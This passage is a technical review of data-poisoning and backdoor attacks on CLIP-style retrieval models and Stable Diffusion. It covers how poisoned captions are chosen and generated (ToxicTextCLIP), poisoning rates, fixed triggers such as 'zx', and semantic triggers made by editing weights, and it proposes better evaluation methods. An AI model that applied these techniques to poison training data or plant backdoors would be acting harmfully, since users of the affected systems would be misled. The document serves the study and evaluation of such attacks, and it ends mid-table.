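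The utility test is lenient because the team looked for the right image within batches of images, which is easier than finding it in the whole gallery. Only one in twenty queries here is about sheep, so their results barely affect the average. A sheep caption can also retrieve both its own photograph and an aeroplane in the first ten results, which counts as a success for both the attack and the utility test. A tester who wants to know what happened to people searching for sheep needs to report the utility of sheep queries separately.

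### Different queries, datasets and models

To test longer queries, the team repeated each caption two or three times, which raised the average length from 9 words to 18 and then 27. For Attack I, Hit@5 fell from 0.920 to 0.864 and then 0.856. They concluded that longer text weakens the attack, perhaps because CLIP embeds it poorly. However, the total drop is only eight queries out of 125, and repeated captions are unlike most long queries. Real ones add details, such as a fence or a farmer, that might lead the model to retrieve other images, and the team didn't test the effect of such details here.

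The association also held when the model was trained on Visual Genome and tested on PASCAL. The Visual Genome training set had 540,378 pairs, with up to five descriptions per image. An aeroplane ranked first for 36% of sheep queries and was in the top ten for 96%, with a MinRank of 2.0. These scores are about the same as those of the model poisoned on Flickr-PASCAL.

The team selected the sheep in Visual Genome by keyword, and one of the keywords was "goat", so their source meaning included goats. But their test queries were PASCAL's sheep captions, so the scores don't show whether a search for goats would also return aeroplanes. The keywords for aeroplanes were "plane" and "jet", which may have let in some jet skis. When keywords define the source meaning, the test queries should cover everything the keywords can match.

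The attack reached a similar MinRank with three image encoders: ViT-B/32; ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller squares; and ViT-L/14, which has about three times as many parameters. Carlini and Terzis had found larger models easier to backdoor, but the models they compared were far smaller and trained from scratch.

### How many poisoned pairs

Yang and colleagues tried five poisoning rates on Flickr-PASCAL between 0.02% and 0.08%, or about 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pairs. The attack improved as the rate rose. With about 50 pairs, the highest-ranked aeroplane image came sixth on average, even though the training data also contained at least 125 truthful sheep captions.

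An experiment in the appendix, run for a different reason, is relevant to whether the number of poisoned pairs or their proportion matters more. The team kept only one caption per photograph and left the other settings unchanged. At the same poisoning rate of 0.08%, that means about 25 poisoned pairs in Flickr-PASCAL, and about 25 truthful sheep captions among the labelled photographs.

| Flickr-PASCAL | Poisoned pairs | Truthful labelled sheep pairs | MinRank |
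|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, reduced poisoning rate | about 50 | 125 | about 6 |
| One caption per photograph | about 25 | about 25 | 2.9 |
| Full dataset, full poisoning rate | 125 | 125 | 2.2 |

Twenty-five poisoned pairs worked better than fifty when fewer truthful captions contradicted them. On COCO, too, Hit@10 rose from 0.516 to 0.712 after the same reduction, with about a fifth as many poisoned pairs. These results suggest that the number of poisoned pairs alone doesn't decide the outcome. They don't show that the truthful sheep captions dilute the attack, because the rest of the dataset shrank by the same factor. Each result also comes from a single run, and the model trained for fewer steps on the smaller datasets.

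A useful test report includes the number and rate of poisoned pairs and an estimate of how many clean captions express the source meaning. This estimate is hard to make when much of the data has no labels.

### Choosing the two concepts

To check whether Attack II works beyond sheep and aeroplanes, the team ran it on every combination of PASCAL's 20 classes. The average MinRank was around 10 in most cases, so the attack works for a wide range of concepts. Sheep and aeroplanes, the pair in the headline results, had a MinRank of 2.2, which makes them a much easier pair than most.

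A MinRank of 10 is hard to judge without knowing how the clean model ranks the same images. If the gallery of 500 were in random order, the best of the 25 target images would rank about 19th on average. But a clean model tends to put a whole unrelated class near the bottom together, which is why the baseline for sheep and aeroplanes was 51. A search for sheep, however, may well rank a cow near the top without any poisoning. The team's chart of all the combinations shows only the poisoned models' ranks, so some of the good scores for similar classes may have little to do with the attack. Anyone repeating the experiment should also report the clean model's rank for every pair.

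The class "person" resisted the attack as a target, whatever the source class. The team found people in many training photographs that carried other labels, such as a "chair" photograph of several people sitting together and a "tvmonitor" photograph of a man with his laptop. Captions often don't mention the labelled object, as in "A family poses for a picture while out at a restaurant." The data therefore contains far more truthful pairs about people than the labels suggest, so the poisoned pairs make up a smaller share of the pairs about people than the team intended.

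That explanation is plausible, but the scoring may add to the effect, because only photographs labelled "person" count as hits. If a poisoned model responds to a sheep query with a photograph of a family at a restaurant that is labelled as another class, the result counts as a failure even though the model has linked sheep with people. With a target this common, a tester would have to label every photograph in the gallery that shows a person before concluding that the attack had failed.

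In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks chose both the concepts and the individual examples at random, and so risked failure when many benign examples diluted the poison. Their module, MP-Nav, makes both choices for an existing attack. It looks for two concepts with similar meanings, and then for examples robust enough to keep their effect among the clean data. The team applied it to AtoB, evidently the class-to-class attack described above, and to ShadowCast, which targets models that generate text about images. They report that it significantly improved both attacks while preserving utility.

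Similar concepts should be easier to link because their embeddings start close together, so training has to move them less. But the clean model also confuses similar concepts more often, so improvement over random choice means little unless the clean model's error rate is measured for each pair. A high success rate for sheep and goats could include many errors the clean model would also make.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later tested their own defence against MP-Nav. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 94.33% of the time, but the victim was a generative model, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of concept selection. A filter based on image-text similarity caught none of the poisoned pairs, but it also caught none of plain ShadowCast's, so the choice of similar concepts may not be why the filter missed MP-Nav's pairs.

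Similar concepts are still worth testing because people are less likely to notice the errors they produce. The plain-language summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model that confuses one type of medicine with another. Anyone searching for sheep would notice an aeroplane in the results, but someone searching for a medicine might miss a pill of the wrong type. Dissimilar concepts give a clearer measurement because the clean model almost never confuses them. A tester who has the resources should include both kinds.

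### Which encoder learns the association

To find out where the association forms, Yang and colleagues repeated Attack II with one or both encoders frozen, so that training could not change them. The table gives averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL.

| Encoder trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| Image only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
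| Text only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 83.6 |

Training either encoder alone is enough for the poisoning to work. Freezing the text encoder doesn't protect a model, even though the trigger is text, because training the image encoder can still move the embeddings of aeroplane images towards the fixed caption embeddings.

Training only the text encoder, with the image encoder frozen, put an aeroplane in first place more often, while training only the image encoder gave a better average rank and more hits in the first ten. The single runs on COCO show the same pattern. Hit@1 was 0.032 for text only and 0.008 for image only, while MinRank was 23.2 for text only and 17.6 for image only. This may be because training the text encoder moves some sheep captions very close to the aeroplane images but leaves others farther away, whereas training the image encoder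 moves the aeroplane images moderately close to all the sheep captions.

In the bottom row of the table, where both encoders are frozen, MinRank had a standard deviation of 20 over the five runs. A frozen model always ranks the same gallery the same way, so something in the test must have changed between runs, perhaps the division of PASCAL into training and test halves. If so, the spread in the other rows reflects the choice of photographs as well as chance in training.

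The paper contradicts itself on which encoder changes more. The team measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of the same test item in the clean and poisoned models. According to the main text, image embeddings moved further on both datasets. But the appendix reports five repeats of the Flickr-PASCAL measurement in which text embeddings moved further, by an average of 0.103 against 0.094 for images, a statistically significant difference. In the versions of the datasets with one caption per photograph, image embeddings moved further than text embeddings, by 0.047 against 0.044 on Flickr-PASCAL and 0.064 against 0.047 on COCO. Five runs deserve more weight than one, so text probably moved further on the full Flickr-PASCAL dataset, while images moved further in both COCO measurements.

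These distances may have little to do with the attack. They are averages over all the test items, and only one in ten PASCAL items shows a sheep or an aeroplane. On Flickr-PASCAL, the distances also fell by about half when the team kept one caption per photograph, which would have cut the training steps to about a fifth. The attack still reached a Hit@10 of 0.944. This suggests that much of the distance comes from ordinary differences between two fine-tuned models. To isolate the poison's effect, a tester would need to measure the distance between two separately trained clean models and report the distances for sheep captions and aeroplane photographs apart from the rest.

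## Machine-written captions and the ToxicTextCLIP experiments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model with human-written sheep captions. Yao and colleagues trained their victim models from scratch and used a program, ToxicTextCLIP, to choose and write the poisoned captions. In their main experiment, the model misclassified 23 of 24 chosen photographs, compared with 15 when the captions came from the older method. They also report backdoors with higher scores, but a fixed string activates those, so they are not evidence about semantic triggers.

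### Two problems with reused captions

The easiest way to collect captions about a class is to search a dataset for its name. Carlini and Terzis did this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* and found that a search for "basketball" also returns a caption about a hoop with no net on the side of a house. Most of the captions described the intended class, so their attack still worked.

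Yao and colleagues point out that a caption about the right class may also describe a background that has little to do with it. One of their examples is "casual young girl leaning on an opened refrigerator". If an attacker pairs this caption with a photograph of an aeroplane, training pulls the photograph towards refrigerators but also towards young girls. ToxicTextCLIP produced a caption that places the refrigerator in a kitchen between dish cabinets, and a reader could guess the word "refrigerator" if it were missing. On the team's measure of similarity to the class, the first caption scores 75.30 and the second 87.72. The team also scored the backgrounds alone for two classes, "bucket" and "hare", and more than half scored below 60%.

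The other problem is that many classes have too few usable captions. In a corpus of a million pairs, over half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30. An attacker targeting one of those classes must repeat captions or write new ones, and repeating a caption does little to spread the association to other wordings.

### Choosing and writing the captions

ToxicTextCLIP has two components, a selector and a generator, which the paper calls an augmenter. The selector starts from captions that match keywords for the class and tries to separate the class from the background in each one. It deletes words in many combinations, up to a fixed number, and treats each remainder as a possible description of the background. OpenAI's released CLIP model then scores the remainders, and the best one matches the caption's photograph closely while resembling the class as little as possible. The selector represents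 the class by averaging the embeddings of many label sentences, such as "a photo of a zebra".

The selector then ranks the captions by how closely their backgrounds resemble the class. Suppose the class is sheep and there are two invented captions, "Two lambs graze on a green hillside" and "A lamb sits on a sofa in a flat". Without the lambs, the first leaves grazing on a hillside and the second leaves a sofa in a flat. The selector would rank the first caption higher because grazing on a hillside is closer to the idea of sheep.

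The generator takes a selected caption's embedding, adds some of the embedding of the matching photograph, and turns the result back into text with a small network trained on captions. It produces several versions, and a filter keeps those that share the fewest words with the captions already kept. The new captions then join the pool for another round of selection.

The earlier derivation for a linear encoder implies that both components should help, because the captions agree more closely about the class and differ more in everything else. The selector also has a more direct advantage because it selects captions with backgrounds close to the average of the label sentences, so pulling a photograph towards those captions also pulls it towards the sentences used in the zero-shot test. Plots in the paper show that the generated captions cluster more tightly around the centre of their class than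 the originals do.

### The attack on 24 photographs

Yao and colleagues trained each victim model, which had a ResNet-50 image encoder, for 10 epochs on a million pairs from either Conceptual Captions (CC3M) or YFCC. They picked 24 photographs at random, assigned each a random ImageNet class, and paired each photograph with 35 captions about its assigned class. Here the class is the source meaning and the photograph is the target, although the paper calls the class the target.

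The attack succeeds on a photograph if the model classifies it as the assigned class. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Training data | Poisoned captions | Successes | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | None | 0 of 24 | 0% | 33.43% |
| | Older method | 15 of 24 | 62.50% | 31.52% |
| | ToxicTextCLIP | 23 of 24 | 95.83% | 32.23% |
| YFCC | None | 0 of 24 | 0% | 11.01% |
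| | Older method | 16 of 24 | 66.67% | 9.49% |
| | ToxicTextCLIP | 22 of 24 | 91.67% | 9.02% |

The clean models made none of the 24 errors, so chance doesn't explain the successes. But each photograph accounts for about four percentage points, and the two methods differ by eight photographs on one dataset and six on the other.

The older method is the single-image attack of Yang and colleagues, but the scores come from Yao and colleagues, who reran the attack during pretraining and scored it by classification. Yang and colleagues had measured how often sheep captions retrieved the chosen image with a fine-tuned model.

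Ordinary captions can succeed more often than they did in the rerun. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) also trained a ResNet-50 model on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They followed Carlini and Terzis's method, which takes captions from a search for the class name or from CLIP's standard label sentences. With 50 captions per photograph and 24 epochs of training, the attack succeeded on 15 of 16 photographs, or 93.75%. ToxicTextCLIP reached about the same rate with fewer captions and less than half the training, so its captions may save the attacker some effort without enabling anything new.

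Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman poisoned all 16 photographs in a single training run to save computing time, whereas Carlini and Terzis had trained 32 separate models. Yao and colleagues appear to have used a single run too. If so, their 24 photographs contributed 840 poisoned pairs, or 0.084% of the training data, although each false association came from only 35 of them. A single run also doesn't show how much the score would vary if the team retrained the model.

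On Conceptual Captions, the attack had put half of the photographs in the wrong class by the second epoch. When the team enlarged the dataset at a constant poisoning rate, success rose quickly and then levelled off. They take this as evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than the rate. That is plausible for a single photograph, since the truthful captions in a larger dataset are attached to other pictures. When the target is a whole class of images, truthful pairs may still dilute the attack.

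### The cost to ordinary accuracy

Yao and colleagues say the attacks preserve clean accuracy. On Conceptual Captions, ToxicTextCLIP's single-image attack lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but one of the backdoored models scored above the clean one, so a difference of that size may be due to chance. On YFCC, the single-image attack lowered accuracy by 2 points, nearly a fifth of the clean model's 11%. All six poisoned YFCC models in the main results scored below the clean one. Each dataset had only one clean model for comparison, and a second clean run would show whether the first scored unusually high by chance.

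It isn't clear what clean accuracy measures here. The team computed it on the validation images of Conceptual Captions, which have captions but no class labels, and the paper doesn't explain how they decided which class was correct. They also tested the YFCC models on images from a different collection than the training data, which may explain some of those models' low scores.

These models are weak. The undefended model that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained on a similar set of one million pairs classified only 9.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Attacking such a model gives limited information about how a poisoned association would spread through the vocabulary of a stronger one.

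### Varied captions and semantic triggers

The single-image attack pairs one photograph with many phrasings of a class, so its training data fits the description of a semantic trigger. The evaluation doesn't test for one, because classification uses label sentences that contain the class name. An ASR of 95.83% shows that the model linked the photographs to names such as "refrigerator", but not whether a description of a tall white appliance for keeping food cold would also lead to the photograph. Yao and colleagues define a search version of the attack, in which a caption about the class should retrieve the photograph, but they report no search scores for it.

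The poisoned captions may also depend on the class name. The selector draws its candidates from a keyword search, and the sample captions in the paper all contain the class name. The generator could write a caption without it, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

Carlini and Terzis give a reason to expect a poisoned model to respond somewhat to other wordings too. When 35 different captions share one photograph, it is simpler to move the photograph's embedding towards the captions than to move every caption's embedding towards the photograph. The text encoder would then still represent refrigerators much as before, so a reworded search would find the photograph if the encoder already placed the new wording near those captions.

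The poisoning experiment in ToxicTextCLIP corresponds to Attack I of Yang and colleagues, carried out in pretraining, because ToxicTextCLIP does not include a class-to-class attack with a semantic trigger.

### Backdoors with fixed triggers

The other two attacks in the paper use the same method to plant backdoors. One is triggered by the rare word "zx" and the other by the sentence "Please return high-quality results." The team paired photographs of boats with captions about other things and appended the trigger to each caption. The word backdoor used 20 boat photographs with five captions each, and the sentence backdoor used 50 photographs. To test the models, the team appended the same trigger to COCO captions and checked whether searches with those captions returned boats.

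For comparison, the team appended the triggers to randomly chosen training captions. The table gives Hit@1.

| Training data | Trigger | Random captions | ToxicTextCLIP captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | "zx" | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| | Sentence | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| YFCC | "zx" | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| | Sentence | 67.04% | 79.10% |

The paper reports a score of 0.38% for a clean model. Its clean scores for the two datasets are identical at Hit@1, Hit@5 and Hit@10. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match on all three, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The backdoor scores are so much higher that this possible error hardly affects the comparison.

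In the single-image attack, the poisoned captions express one meaning in different words, so the model learns that meaning, whereas the backdoor captions describe many different things and share only the trigger, so the model learns the trigger. Yao and colleagues say they wanted the backdoor captions to be diverse and unrelated to boats so that the model would associate the target with the trigger. The Hit@1 of 98.68% shows that the model learned the trigger string. It isn't evidence of the strength of semantic triggers, because the trigger stayed the same while the captions around it varied.

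The sentence trigger does have a meaning, but the paper reports no test of a reworded version, which would have been easy to add. If "Please show me good results" also returned boats, the model would have learned something broader than the exact sentence.

Yao and colleagues also tested the models in CLIPDraw, a program that uses CLIP to draw a picture from a prompt. They asked for a photo of a cat, with the trigger sentence at the end. When they scored the backdoored model's drawing against "cat" and "boat", it received 100% for "boat". They also made a plain request for a cat using the model from the single-image attack, which had relabelled single photographs. That drawing received 84% for "cat", compared with 80% for a clean model. The team conclude that the single-image attack's effect on generated images stays local. These results are only a first indication because they used one prompt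 per condition.

### Removing one component at a time

The team removed the selector and the generator in turn to see what each contributes. In the paper's text, the attack on Conceptual Captions reached 83.33% without the selector and 87.50% without the generator, but these two figures are swapped in the table. The counts below follow the tables.

| Poisoned captions | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
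|---|---|---|
| Older method | 15 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Generator without selector | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Selector without generator | 20 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Both | 23 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

For Conceptual Captions, the discrepancy between the text and the table amounts to one photograph. The table is more likely to be correct, because on YFCC the text and the table agree, and both rank the two components in the same order as the Conceptual Captions table. We can't tell from either version which component matters more, since a difference of one photograph could easily reverse in another run. The results do suggest that either component alone improves on the older method, by three to six photographs.

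The backdoor results don't have this contradiction and show the effect of each component more clearly. Removing the selector lowered Hit@1 more than removing the generator did, for both triggers on both datasets. With the sentence trigger on Conceptual Captions, Hit@1 was 78.91% without the selector and 91.34% without the generator. With "zx" on Conceptual Captions, generated captions without selection scored 65.26%, which is worse than the random captions. These results don't justify the same ranking for semantic triggers, because captions serve a different purpose in a backdoor attack.

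Some of ToxicTextCLIP's advantage over the older method may also come from having enough different captions, whatever their backgrounds, a possibility the ablation leaves open. If over half of ImageNet's classes have fewer than 30 usable captions, the older method must often have had fewer than 35 different captions per photograph, unless the random draw happened to favour common classes. The paper doesn't say whether the team repeated captions to make up the number.

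The captions also strengthened attacks that work through altered images. Combining them with MetaPoison, an existing image-poisoning method, raised the success rate from 27.45% to 35.19%, and combining them with a pixel-patch backdoor raised Hit@1 from 79.27% to 85.73%.

### What variety added

The most informative comparison for semantic triggers is between methods that generate more and less varied captions. A generator usually builds a sentence with beam search, which extends the few most probable beginnings word by word and tends to produce near-copies. Diverse beam search penalises candidates for resembling each other. The ToxicTextCLIP experiments tested both, with and without the filter that favours captions with few words in common.

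Variety is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences, so a set with no repeated sequences scores 1. The last two columns give Hit@1 for the backdoors.

| Method | Distinct two-word sequences | Single-image attack | "zx" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.56 | 18 of 24 | 77.57% | 83.27% |
| Diverse beam search | 0.60 | 20 of 24 | 79.18% | 86.31% |
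| Beam search and filter | not reported | 22 of 24 | 89.35% | 96.52% |
| Diverse beam search and filter | 0.97 | 23 of 24 | 92.66% | 98.68% |

All three attacks improve at every step down the table, and the filter adds more than the change of search method. Selected captions without rewriting succeeded on 20 photographs (21 according to the text), compared with 18 for the generator with plain beam search, and both backdoors show the same pattern. Machine-written captions gave the attacker no advantage when they were near-copies of each other but helped once the filter had made them different, which agrees with the linear derivation.

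Captions can score high on this measure even if they all share a word. Suppose 35 captions of 12 words each have nothing in common except "refrigerator". They contain 420 words, 386 of them different, so the single-word score is 0.92. No two-word sequence repeats, so the two-word score is 1. Captions can therefore look almost perfectly varied and still teach the model the class name as a fixed trigger. To rule that out, a tester would have to count how many poisoned captions omit the name.

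## Measuring whether the model learned a meaning or a word

A model that returned aeroplanes only for the word "sheep" could score nearly as well in the published tests as one that returned them for any description of sheep. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report separate results for queries that share no words with the poisoned captions, so a high Hit@K in their experiments could come from either kind of model. Telling the two apart requires different queries, and usually more of them.

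### Shared words in the published tests

Yang and colleagues took their poisoned captions from one half of PASCAL and their sheep queries from the other. They describe the captions in their datasets as simple, single sentences about one object. People who describe sheep in that style mostly write "sheep", and they often mention a field or grass. A query can therefore differ from every poisoned caption even if all its words appear in them.

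Suppose 110 of the 125 queries contain the word "sheep" (the 110 is invented). A model that responded only to that word could reach a Hit@10 of 0.88. The measured average over five runs was 0.958, or only about ten more successful queries.

A query tests whether the model learned a meaning only if the query's words are missing from all the poisoned captions, so leaving out the class label isn't enough. The query about two lambs grazing on grass doesn't contain "sheep", but at least one of the 125 poisoned captions from the same collection probably mentions a lamb. If so, the model was trained on the word "lamb" too.

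The attack also succeeded with a frozen text encoder, which is some indirect evidence about whether the model learned a meaning or a word. Training could not change how that model encoded any word, so a reworded query must retrieve aeroplanes to the extent that pretrained CLIP already placed it near the poisoned captions. This evidence is not conclusive, because pretrained CLIP groups captions partly by meaning and partly by wording. The text encoder could also change in the main experiment, so the frozen-encoder result may not apply there.

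As a first check, anyone could rerun the attack and sort the 125 queries by the words they share with the poisoned captions, because PASCAL is public and Yang and colleagues released their code. The group with no shared words would probably be very small.

### Six sets of queries

A better test uses six sets of queries. In the examples below, every poisoned caption contains "sheep" and none contains "lamb". The last two columns give the expected share of queries that return an aeroplane.

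| Query set | Example | If the model learned the word | If it learned the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained captions | "A sheep stands in a green field" | High | High |
| New captions with the trained words | "Three sheep in a field behind a fence" | High | High |
| Paraphrases with no shared content word | "Lambs follow their mother up a hillside" | Low | High |
| Related concepts | "A goat outside a barn" | Low | Low to moderate |
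| The same word in another sense | "The black sheep of the family arrives at a wedding" | High | Low |
| Unrelated captions | "A bowl of soup on a table" | Low | Low |

The paraphrases and the other-sense captions are the most useful for telling whether the model learned a meaning or a word. If it learned the meaning, the paraphrases should score high and the other-sense captions low. If it learned the word, the reverse should happen. The captions used in training show whether the attack worked at all. If they score high but new captions with the same words score low, the model has memorised particular sentences.

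Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" and "on". The comparison should ignore endings, so that "lambs" counts as the same word as "lamb". It should also include words that describe the scenery. If "grass" appears in most of the poisoned captions, a paraphrase about lambs on grass may succeed because it contains that word.

Varied poisoned captions make these paraphrases hard to write. Once the captions have used "sheep", "lamb", "ewe" and "flock", the remaining words are mostly zoological terms, which even an unpoisoned CLIP handles badly. In a controlled experiment, the tester can avoid this by reserving a common word before training. The tester trains one model on poisoned captions that use "sheep" but never "lamb", then queries it with "lamb", and repeats the test on a second model with the words swapped. If the association carries over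 in both directions, it can't be due to one of the words being easier for CLIP.

The other-sense captions need checking on a clean model first. CLIP may not understand the idiom about the black sheep of the family, and a clean model may retrieve photographs of sheep for it. If so, the model is treating the query as a description of the animal, and an aeroplane in the poisoned model's results would not show that it learned the word rather than the meaning. A word is easier to test if its other sense is more visual. With "crane", for example, a tester could poison captions about the bird and query with a crane on a building site.

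Zhong and colleagues used a comparable control in their attack on models that answer questions about images. The word "red" activated the backdoor when the picture showed a white curtain but not when it showed a red bus, so the word alone can't be the trigger.

Testing captions about related concepts shows how far the association spreads. Some spread is likely, because when Yang and colleagues plotted pretrained CLIP's embeddings of PASCAL, captions from different classes overlapped more than images did. If captions about goats and farms return aeroplanes as often as captions about lambs, the source meaning is broader than sheep. Some of the unrelated captions should reuse the scenery of the poisoned ones, as in "A bicycle in a green field", to check whether the setting alone can trigger the attack.

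### A worked example

The table gives invented results for a clean model and two poisoned ones. Each figure is the number of queries, out of 100, that returned an aeroplane in the first ten results.

| Query set | Clean model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained captions | 3 | 97 | 97 |
| New captions with the trained words | 3 | 94 | 94 |
| Paraphrases with no shared content word | 4 | 18 | 86 |
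| Related concepts | 6 | 12 | 31 |
| The same word in another sense | 5 | 71 | 14 |
| Unrelated captions | 5 | 6 | 6 |

An ordinary held-out test would mostly consist of queries from the second row, so both models would get a Hit@10 of 0.94. The other rows show that model A has learned a word, while model B has learned a meaning.

To compare models whose attacks differ in strength, divide the rise for one query set by the rise for new captions with the trained words:

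$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{poisoned} - \text{clean, for the set in question}}{\text{poisoned} - \text{clean, for new captions with the trained words}}$$

Carry-over to paraphrases is (18 − 4) / (94 − 3) ≈ 0.15 in model A and (86 − 4) / (94 − 3) ≈ 0.90 in model B. Carry-over to the other sense of the word is 0.73 in model A and 0.10 in model B.

Results will often be mixed. A model can learn both the word and the meaning, in which case paraphrases and captions that use the word in another sense both score well above their scores on the clean model. If unrelated captions also score higher, the target images have probably become more likely to appear for any query. The dog photograph that Yang and colleagues used as a single target on COCO already behaved somewhat like this at baseline.

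Hit@K doesn't measure the strength of the effect, because a query counts as a hit whether the aeroplane barely reaches tenth place or easily ranks first. The change in cosine similarity between the queries and the target images is more sensitive. Suppose the average similarity for paraphrases is 0.10 in the clean model and 0.24 in the poisoned one, while for unrelated captions it rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The 0.02 rise for unrelated captions reflects a general difference between the two models, so the poisoning accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.14 rise for paraphrases. The derivation for a linear encoder also predicts this quantity.

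### Controls

All of these comparisons need a clean model trained in the same way but without the poisoned pairs. It also helps to train a third model on the same aeroplane photographs paired with captions about randomly chosen subjects. Any rise in aeroplanes for sheep queries in this model comes from false captions in general, not from the link with sheep.

The clean model also shows which paraphrases are fair tests. Before looking at the poisoned model's results, the tester should drop any paraphrase for which the clean model doesn't return sheep. Otherwise, it's easy to drop paraphrases because their results are inconvenient.

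People should check the paraphrases without knowing which set each caption belongs to or how the model responded. They can judge whether each caption describes a sheep and whether it describes anything else that might explain the result. Language models write paraphrases quickly but sometimes change the meaning or reuse a banned word. A CLIP similarity score can't replace the human check, because it favours wordings that CLIP already treats as alike, and the test is supposed to measure how CLIP treats them.

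Testing one pair of concepts isn't enough. Sheep and aeroplanes were unusually easy to link, and the published results for the other PASCAL pairs don't separate words from meanings either. Testing a few pairs, some easy to link and some hard, with all six query sets would be more informative.

Testers should also repeat the training with different random seeds. If they also change the split between training and test photographs, they should vary it separately from the seed so they can tell whether a difference between runs comes from the training or from the queries.

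Finally, the tester should report utility separately for aeroplane queries and sheep queries. Poisoning moves the embeddings of aeroplane photographs towards those of captions about sheep, which could make aeroplanes harder to find when someone searches for them, or bring sheep into those results.

### How much a small test can tell

If $p$ is the measured share of hits and $n$ the number of independent queries, an approximate 95% interval is

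$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Yang and colleagues measured a Hit@1 of 0.320 over 125 queries when the target was a single aeroplane photograph. The formula gives a margin of error of ±0.08, or a range from 0.24 to 0.40.

That range is too narrow because the queries aren't independent: they are captions of only 25 photographs, five for each. If one caption about a black sheep and a white sheep retrieves the aeroplane, the other four captions of the same photograph probably will too. With $m$ captions per photograph and a correlation of $r$ between their outcomes, the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the ±0.08 to ±0.14, as if there were only 42 queries. If all five captions always agreed, the margin would be ±0.18, as if there were 25. Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation. A tester with the individual results can avoid estimating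 it by resampling whole photographs, each with all its captions, and measuring how much the score varies.

The interval also covers only the choice of queries, and another training run may give a different model. For example, the same paper's test of longer queries includes captions at their normal length, for the same attack on the same dataset, and there Hit@1 is 0.240 instead of 0.320, or 30 queries instead of 40. Hit@5 is almost identical, at 0.920 and 0.928.

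With the whole aeroplane class as the target, five runs gave an average Hit@1 of 0.208 (95% interval about 0.13 to 0.29) and a standard deviation of 0.065. If the queries were independent and the model were the same in every run, drawing new queries each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.036. The extra spread must come from training, correlation between captions of the same photograph, or both.

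The experiments with 24 photographs are even less precise. With so few photographs, the formula above can give limits over 100%, so the intervals here use Wilson's method, which avoids this.

| Attack on Conceptual Captions | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 23 of 24 | 95.83% | 80% to 99% |
| Older method | 15 of 24 | 62.50% | 43% to 79% |

If the two attacks were equally effective and used separate photographs, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. A gap as large as the one on YFCC, where the counts were 22 and 16, would occur about 7% of the time. Yao and colleagues have fairly good evidence of an improvement on the first dataset and weaker evidence on YFCC. If both attacks used the same 24 photographs, a list of the photographs on which each attack succeeded would allow a more precise comparison.

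Small samples also make some errors easy to spot. Yao and colleagues report an ASR of 64.17% for one model trained with a defence, but with 24 photographs the ASR can be 62.50% (15 successes) or 66.67% (16 successes) and nothing in between. The reported figure may be a misprint or an average over several runs.

A result of zero needs an interval too. If none of 20 other-sense captions returns an aeroplane, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 captions, the upper limit falls to 3%. Good idioms and double meanings are scarce, so this set will often be the smallest and give the least certain result.

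The number of queries a tester needs depends on how small a difference they need to detect. In the worked example, twenty paraphrases would be enough to tell model A from model B. Distinguishing a hit rate of 86% from one of 70%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 100 independent captions in each set. Using more captions doesn't make up for training only one model or testing only one pair of concepts.

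### Paraphrased triggers in image generators

The closest published experiment with deliberately varied paraphrases concerns text-to-image generators. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL that are triggered by the description of a whole scene. When a prompt describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, for example, the altered model draws an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

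Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn a prompt into embeddings. The image-generating network multiplies those embeddings by two kinds of matrices, the key and value projections, and uses the results to generate the image. Chen and colleagues edited only these matrices and left the text encoder unchanged. They wrote 11 wordings of the scene and, over 800 steps, adjusted the matrices so that each wording produced roughly the same keys and values as the astronaut prompt does in a clean model. The attacker edits the model's weights directly and distributes the altered model, so the attack involves no poisoned data.

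To test this, the team had GPT-5 write 100 new prompts with similar meanings. The attack succeeded on all 100 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of trigger and target, the average success rate was 99.94% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.63% for XL. It stayed above 99% in all the repeats with six random seeds. In this respect, the experiment is more thorough than those on CLIP-style models.

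Rewording the trigger doesn't rule out that the model learned the word "butterfly" rather than the meaning, because all 12 wordings listed in the appendix contain it, including the 11 that form the basic set. Only the other words vary: the cat is also called a kitty or a feline, the yard is also called a garden, and the cat chases, pursues or runs after its prey. The illustrated test prompts include two that also contain "butterfly" and one that appears to use emoji for the animals. The paper gives no separate success rate for prompts without the word.

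Their test of incomplete scenes helps a little. Each percentage below shows how often the model still drew the target when the prompt described only part of the scene or a different scene.

| What is missing or different | Example | Version 1.5 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| The chase | "That kitty from the yard is with the fluttering butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
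| The butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
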